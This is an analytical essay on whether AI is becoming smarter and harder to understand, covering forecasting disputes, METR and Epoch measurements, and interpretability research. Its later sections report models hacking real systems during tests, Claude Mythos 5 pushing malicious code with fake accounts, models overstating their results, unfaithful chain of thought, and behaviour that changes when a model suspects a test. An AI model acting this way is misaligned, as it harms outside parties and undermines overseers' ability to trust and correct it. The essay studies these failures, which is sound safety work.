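The argument between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 was partly about whether it makes sense to rank minds on a single scale. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the main passage from Pinker's September letter. Pinker complained that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull humans, clever humans and AI to omniscience. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and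 others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point machines will pass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for where, so there is no reason to expect it to stop just short of the human level.

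Alexander also argues that different mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found a similar pattern in rats, in primates and across animal species. He says the AI models that are best at translating are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training.

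This comparison with *g* is loose, because models' abilities could rise together even if they had little to do with one another. Each generation of models is built with more computing power and more data, which could improve many abilities at once, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age. For someone worried about superintelligence, though, it hardly matters why the abilities rise together, as long as they do.

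Pinker makes a good point about observation. You can't work out by reasoning alone whether a new drug damages the liver, however clever you are. A better scientist may need fewer trials, but somebody still has to run them and wait for the results. This limits how fast a superintelligence could advance medicine, but it doesn't limit AI to the human level, since some people already learn far more than others from the same observations. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also doesn't require omniscience.

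Alexander then reviewed Pinker's forecasting record. He says Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. A larger argument followed in June 2022. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson wrote that Pinker and the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies were on a table after two were put there and a third was added. Alexander predicted that bigger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 stopped making them. In 2023 Pinker observed that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

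Pinker was more careful than Alexander suggests. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each bigger GPT would avoid the last one's blunders. His reason, which he credited to Marcus and Davis, was that these systems had no model of the world, and enormous training sets could at best compensate for that. He added that even if bigger versions did avoid the blunders, it wouldn't show that GPT was approaching artificial general intelligence.

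Pinker's forecast was wrong, but he had said in advance that this wouldn't settle the larger question. He still needs to say what would. If a model can stop making the mistakes that supposedly showed its lack of intelligence, and this is no evidence that it is becoming more intelligent, it is hard to see what could change his mind.

Others also expected too little of AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved it in July 2025. Williams also thinks that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

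In his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) discussed *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped write and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one ending, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarked that 2027 was only about six weeks away and that the authors had called it their most likely year. This makes the forecast sound more immediate than it was. The passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027.

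### How long a task can a model do?

METR, the independent evaluator, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method as it stood in May 2026. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and recorded how long they took. There were more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then ran each model six times on each task and fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. A simple curve of this kind is

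*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. The number *h* is the model's time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the chance of success is exactly 1/2. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1. The model would then succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, but it would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 6 hours 45 minutes.

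METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. METR estimates the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

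A model with a 27-hour horizon can't do every job that takes a person 27 hours. The tasks with checkable answers are much tidier than most paid work, and the people METR timed started without background on them, as a new employee would. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scores the result as a whole instead of using automatic checks. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

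In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such figures with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For work that models complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's measurements gave time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as those in either company's data. Naam's ratios apply to the extrapolations, some of which convert a model's score on a general index into hours, and not to METR's measurements themselves. If the OpenAI ratio held everywhere, an hour in the extrapolations would correspond to less than two minutes of real research work.

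### An index, some freelance jobs and a proof

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Different models have taken different tests, so Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different papers. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, up from the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate a 5-point gain takes a little over four months.

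The index summarises performance on many tests in one number, which supports Alexander's case. But it does not show where human performance falls, and it ranks models better than it measures the distance between them. A 5-point gain could mean a few more correct answers in a quiz, or the difference between failing and succeeding at useful research.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents the briefs for 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Human judges then decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Just over a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancers on nearly three in five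 projects, but at this rate of improvement that may not last long.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be, so that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a smooth formula by much more than √*x*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alexander reports that an internal OpenAI model had already solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about fluid flow.

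Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so machines are not limited to repeating what people have already worked out. But mathematics suits them unusually well, for much the same reason as Go does. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so it can identify a model's correct proof after any number of failed attempts.

### When nobody can check the answer

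The November tests also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. For example, it may take years to learn whether a new research direction was the right choice.

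In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that success at a narrow task isn't necessarily a step towards general intelligence, because machines often struggle with things people find easy. Her main example was common sense, the vast amount that everyone knows about objects and other people without learning it from a book. She also doubted that intelligence can exist apart from the body, emotions and culture that shape it in humans.

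Language models have since acquired much of what looked like common sense in 2021, and they can now handle the trophy examples. They did so without bodies, which counts against the strongest version of Mitchell's view. Their weakness in judgement fits the rest of that view, but the weakness could be temporary, since Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

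By Bostrom's standard, then, no public model of late 2026 is smarter than humans. The claim that AI systems are *becoming* smarter is much better supported. They have passed the best people in some fields and are catching up in most of the others that anyone has measured, though the measurements are weighted towards tasks with clear answers.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that comparing AI with human intelligence distracts from the real concern, which is power, the ability to change the world. Human brains have barely changed since prehistoric times, but knowledge, tools and institutions now let us alter the climate. So we should compare AI with people who have AI to help them, rather than with people working unaided.

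They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In both cases they think the limit lies mostly in the world and much less in the human brain. The writer Richard Hanania has made a related argument that intelligence brings diminishing returns, as it plainly does at noughts and crosses. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania describes how this argument led to a long email discussion with Pinker.

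Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, because they put the motors where the steam engine had been. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reason to adopt AI at least as slowly, because it can make serious mistakes.

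This is a convincing account of why a brilliant model might take years to transform medicine, but it is less reassuring about what a model can do entirely with software. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to rebuild a factory. Robbins reports Pinker's suggestion that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is a kind of safeguard. Alexander thinks people will hand over control themselves. Companies have strong commercial reasons to give AI agents more access and less supervision, and each can do so without asking anyone else.

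Williams sympathises with Pinker and Narayanan, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to speed and scale. They suggest that AI will overtake people later, less evenly and with smaller effects than the rationalists expect, but not that it will never do so. He concludes that sceptics have to accept that the rationalists might be right.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the explosion

The delays in the wider economy matter less if AI can improve itself without relying on the rest of the economy. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for several weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias.

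Yudkowsky expected a single project's AI to pull far ahead of all others in weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, and grows if it causes slightly more than one. An AI might likewise improve slowly for years and then, after some small advance, reach the point where each improvement led to more than one further improvement. He thought a small team might reach that point first with a few deep insights.

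Hanson, an economist, thought that progress comes mostly from many small innovations that firms copy from one another or buy, so no single team was likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He also thought that a capable AI would need a vast amount of specific knowledge, which a clever design could not replace. He still thought the change could be very large. Economic growth had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and he estimated that after another such jump the world economy might double in somewhere between a week and a month. He expected the jump to come from computer copies of human brains.

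Much of their disagreement concerned how fast the work would get harder. Suppose that the first improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement doubles the speed at which the AI works on the next. If every improvement needs the same amount of work, they take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and even an endless series would finish within 24 months. (Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation used a series of this kind, starting with a two-year step and reaching infinite computing power within four years.) If each improvement needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the AI keeps getting faster.

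Chollet expects something like the slower cases. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools for making more, and that the number of scientists has grown enormously. He argued that progress has still been roughly steady, because later discoveries are harder to make and researchers spend more of their effort keeping up with one another's work. This may not apply to AI, because copies of a model can share information much more easily than scientists can.

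So far, AI progress has spread mostly as Hanson predicted. The leading models come from a few very rich companies that overtake one another every few months, and Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on its index eight days after Fable's release. Nobody has copied a human brain, though. Hanson also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, but general learning methods worked better, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The models do need vast knowledge, as Hanson said, but they acquire it by training on text. In fairness to Yudkowsky, he was talking about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving AI.

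### AI that works on AI

METR tried to find out how close Anthropic is to that point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying the company's internal test results, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the causes multiply together, help from AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

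The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

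Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the conclusion is right and that the situation "looks rather grim". ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process that drives an intelligence explosion.) He admits that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and no change in pace before or after it, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

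Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work.

AI could double the pace of research without having any ideas of its own. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI cut the coding time to zero, projects would take half as long and the pace would double. To raise the pace further, AI would have to get better at the rest of the job, and it would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips.

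In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested the harder part directly by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

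Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) got a very different result in *TasteVal*. They gave 24 experts and several models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The person or model chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so programming skill gave nobody an advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

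These results can both be right, since picking good experiments for a problem someone has already set is easier than inventing a new method. But choosing experiments well is a large part of research, and it reduces the need for chips, whose supply is one of the most likely bottlenecks. *TasteVal* is therefore better evidence for a continuing speed-up, while Epoch's test is better evidence that AI could not yet sustain one without people.

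Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts soon after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount that their scenario, *AI 2027*, had placed five months later. They now all expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

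That is a large change to make because of one heavily redacted report about one company. If the speedup comes mainly from automated coding, it will level off unless models also learn to come up with new methods. Epoch gave only two models a fair test of this, and both did very badly.

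## Are AI systems becoming harder to understand?

The rationalists' second premise is that AI systems are becoming harder to understand as they become more capable. AI's growing abilities would be much less frightening if people's understanding of it kept pace. Because the premise describes a trend, the most useful studies apply the same method to models of different sizes or generations, but there are surprisingly few of them.

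### How researchers read a network

Many of the units in a network, often called neurons, seem to have more than one function, which makes the network harder to understand. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by using a pattern across several neurons for each thing.

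Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to represent cats, cars and rain. It could use three arrows at equal angles, with (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. To check for a cat, a later unit multiplies each of the layer's numbers by the matching number for a cat, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A cat on its own scores 1 for cat and 0 for car and rain. A car in the rain gives (−1, 0), which scores 0 for cat and 0.5 each for car and rain. The scheme works well as long as few of these appear at once. But a first number of −0.5, taken alone, could mean either a car or rain.

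A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It has a large dictionary of arrows, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and it rewrites the layer's numbers, *x*, as a sum of a few of them in amounts *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part grows when the sum is a poor copy of *x*. The second part grows when the autoencoder uses many arrows, and λ sets the weight of this second part. Researchers then name each arrow, or "feature", by looking at the texts that activate it.

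If 100 features are active at each word of a 1,000-word conversation, there are 100,000 activations to interpret. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes from Anthropic, tried averaging over a whole turn of the conversation before looking for features. In one example, a chatbot says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. However, the averaged features were less useful for distinguishing one passage from another.

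Feature dictionaries also lose much of the information when they copy a model's internal activity. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the dictionary's copy, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### From features to explanations

A list of a model's features doesn't show how they work together. To study this, researchers use circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with substitutes built from readable features and then works out which features affect which. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes doing this for every layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

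Anthropic had applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model was doing.

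Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested the same model on 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the user first said they intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They found that features for detecting harm were combining with a feature for refusal to turn the model's attention away from the correct choice. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%.

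This is a real explanation, because it led to a correct prediction about what would happen if someone changed the mechanism. But explaining this one habit of one small model took a team of specialists. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, claims that researchers understand less than 5% of what leading models compute. It gives no source, and it isn't clear what anyone would count to get that figure.

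Even perfect features might not be enough to understand a model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied connections that look important in the model's weights but do nothing useful, or do harm, when it runs. These connections arise because the model squeezes many features through a narrow channel. Someone reading the weights like computer code would find apparent links between ideas that never actually occur together.

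Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The results appeared to show brain activity related to human emotions because the researchers had not corrected for running thousands of statistical tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that the main interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. They recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

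### Are bigger models harder to read?

Most researchers have assumed that AI systems are becoming harder to understand. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard view that the most detailed analyses have used small models, and that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that current methods can't handle the largest models.

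In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested the assumption on two families of open models by switching off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Venkatesh switched off the most important heads first and continued until the model had lost 80% of its ability at a task, such as continuing a repeated pattern or completing "The capital of France is". When this takes fewer heads, a researcher has fewer places to look to understand how the model does the task.

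| Model | Weights | Heads to break pattern-copying | Heads to break factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 6 | 1 |

The larger Pythia model spread its work over more heads, as the standard view predicts, but the larger Qwen model did not. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's design, in which groups of heads share some of their weights. Most leading models use something similar because it makes them cheaper to run. Venkatesh acknowledges that the design may not be the cause, since the two families also differ in their training.

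Finding the vital head is also only a start, because knowing that a model fails without a part doesn't explain how the model works. In the larger Qwen models, the vital head for factual recall is in the first layer, where damage might simply garble the question. And a model with 7 billion weights is tiny next to the largest models, which have trillions.

Nick Cammarata makes a much more hopeful claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have one main job, and that only 2–4% remain mysterious. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights. In 2023, by comparison, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition,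 and that a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs usually started with one and developed the others from it. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

If he is right, networks mostly do not pack concepts together as in the example of the cat, the car and the rain, and researchers can study neurons directly instead of building dictionaries. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give him some support from work at Anthropic. They found that individual neurons could help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in a model, although the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

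The tools and the standard for "interpretable" changed between the 1.7% and 90% results, so the rise doesn't show that newer models are fifty times clearer. Cammarata says the exact figure depends on where he sets the thresholds. His experiments on image networks make a fairer comparison. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older network were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible.

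testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, admires this work but notes that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. There is also a long way to go from neurons to decisions. Someone who knew the job of every employee in a bank would still need to find out why it had refused a particular loan.

Developers could also build models to be readable from the start, much as Yudkowsky wanted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with an extra module that routes their computation through recognisable concepts. All four of its measures of interpretability improved as the models grew, up to 8 billion weights. The module reduced performance by a small, fixed amount. These results are encouraging, but the leading companies would have to choose to build their models this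 way.

### Two teams give up on the full account

Interpretability teams at the leading companies have become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where it could measure its progress. The team's leader, Nanda (2025), gave an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic researchers wanted to know how a Claude model behaved when it didn't think it was being tested. A simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complicated methods.

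Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had shifted from trying to explain networks fully, which had proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already ran monitors based on such tools, but they were not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

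*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which is built from two copies of the model. The first copy turns a list of internal numbers into a paragraph of English, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the paragraph. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the paragraph has to contain a lot of information about them. Training doesn't directly reward the paragraph for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

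Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool picked up cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so, which a person reading only its answers would have missed. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

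These tools give developers a rough idea of what a model is representing, but not of how it calculates anything. Knowing what a model represents may be more useful for safety than knowing how it calculates. But the change of course is also evidence that two of the best-equipped teams in the world don't expect a full explanation soon. It came just before 2027, the year by which Anthropic had hoped to detect most problems reliably. Cammarata's optimism is a reason not to treat the teams' judgement as final.

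### Can anyone predict the next model?

Developers are good at predicting a model's average performance. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* predicts its largest model's average error to within 0.11 nats, so the probability that model gives to the correct next word typically differs from the prediction by a factor of about 1.12. But developers can't tell from a forecast of the average which new abilities or faults a model will have.

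Even after a model exists, its abilities are getting harder to measure, a point Kinniment and colleagues make in the title of their November report for METR. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, which became too short to measure the best models. Replacing the tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks would have to be about ten times as long a year later, and the cost would rise proportionally.

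A different problem with the open-ended tasks METR added is that someone has to judge the results. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but said much more work is needed, according to Newsroom America. When a model passes every affordable test, its testers know it can do at least that much, but not how much more.

Harmful behaviour can be hard to find even after it has happened. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models at work and disclosed three cases in which a model had broken into other people's systems during a test. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a fourth case, from January, which was discovered only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records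 and found nothing else as serious.

Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 the exercise of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack did no harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

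The institute then built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Company | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
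| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Extrapolating from earlier scores would not have predicted the rise from 8% in Opus 4.8 to 60% in Mythos 5, or the fall to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1. The models' written reasoning was a better guide. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, it was mostly because they had met or expected practical obstacles, not because they judged it wrong. A forecaster who knew this might have guessed that more capable successors would attack more often, as the next models in both families did.

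### Does the written reasoning reflect the real reasons?

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. Developers rely heavily on it to work out what a model is trying to do, but it is useful only to the extent that it reflects what actually drives the model's answer or action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on harder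 questions.

The models don't necessarily have access to their own workings, so they may not have been hiding anything. For example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model said it added the 6 and the 9 and carried the 1. This is the method children learn at school, and the model had learned to describe it from human explanations of addition.

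A chain of thought is harder to dismiss as evidence of a model's reasoning when the model needs it to complete the task. A person can multiply 7 by 8 in their head and then give any account of how they did it, but most people have to write down the real steps to multiply two six-digit numbers. Long, difficult tasks should likewise force a model to put more of its real reasoning into words. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* said that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning had caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be performing badly on purpose.

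The newest models rely less on writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are direct comparisons between generations, made by companies with no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. They are the best evidence that people understand AI systems less and less, at least in this respect.

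### What Mythos 5 answered when asked

During its attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK",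 it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

The models' reasoning rarely looked malicious. In the runs where a model attacked, it considered possible harm to real people in only 11–57% of cases, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also produced many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of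 clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect the motive was to finish the assigned task.

MIRI's distinction between knowing what people value and acting on it was hard to test on GPT-4, but in this experiment the models knew what people valued and didn't act on it. The experiment gives no sign of a secret long-term plan. The models behaved more like an overkeen employee who talks himself into cutting corners than a thief who waits for his chance. The experiment also covers only hacking exercises, where the assignment is to attack something, so the models may behave better elsewhere.

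### Do models know when they are in a test?

Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because they were trained better or because they were more aware of being tested.

Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Its successors raised the possibility much more often. A hypothetical model that attacks 60% of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test, would attack in about 59% of runs if it were suspicious in 2% of them. A new version with the same tendencies that was suspicious in 95% of runs would attack in only 3%, although it would behave no better in real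 use.

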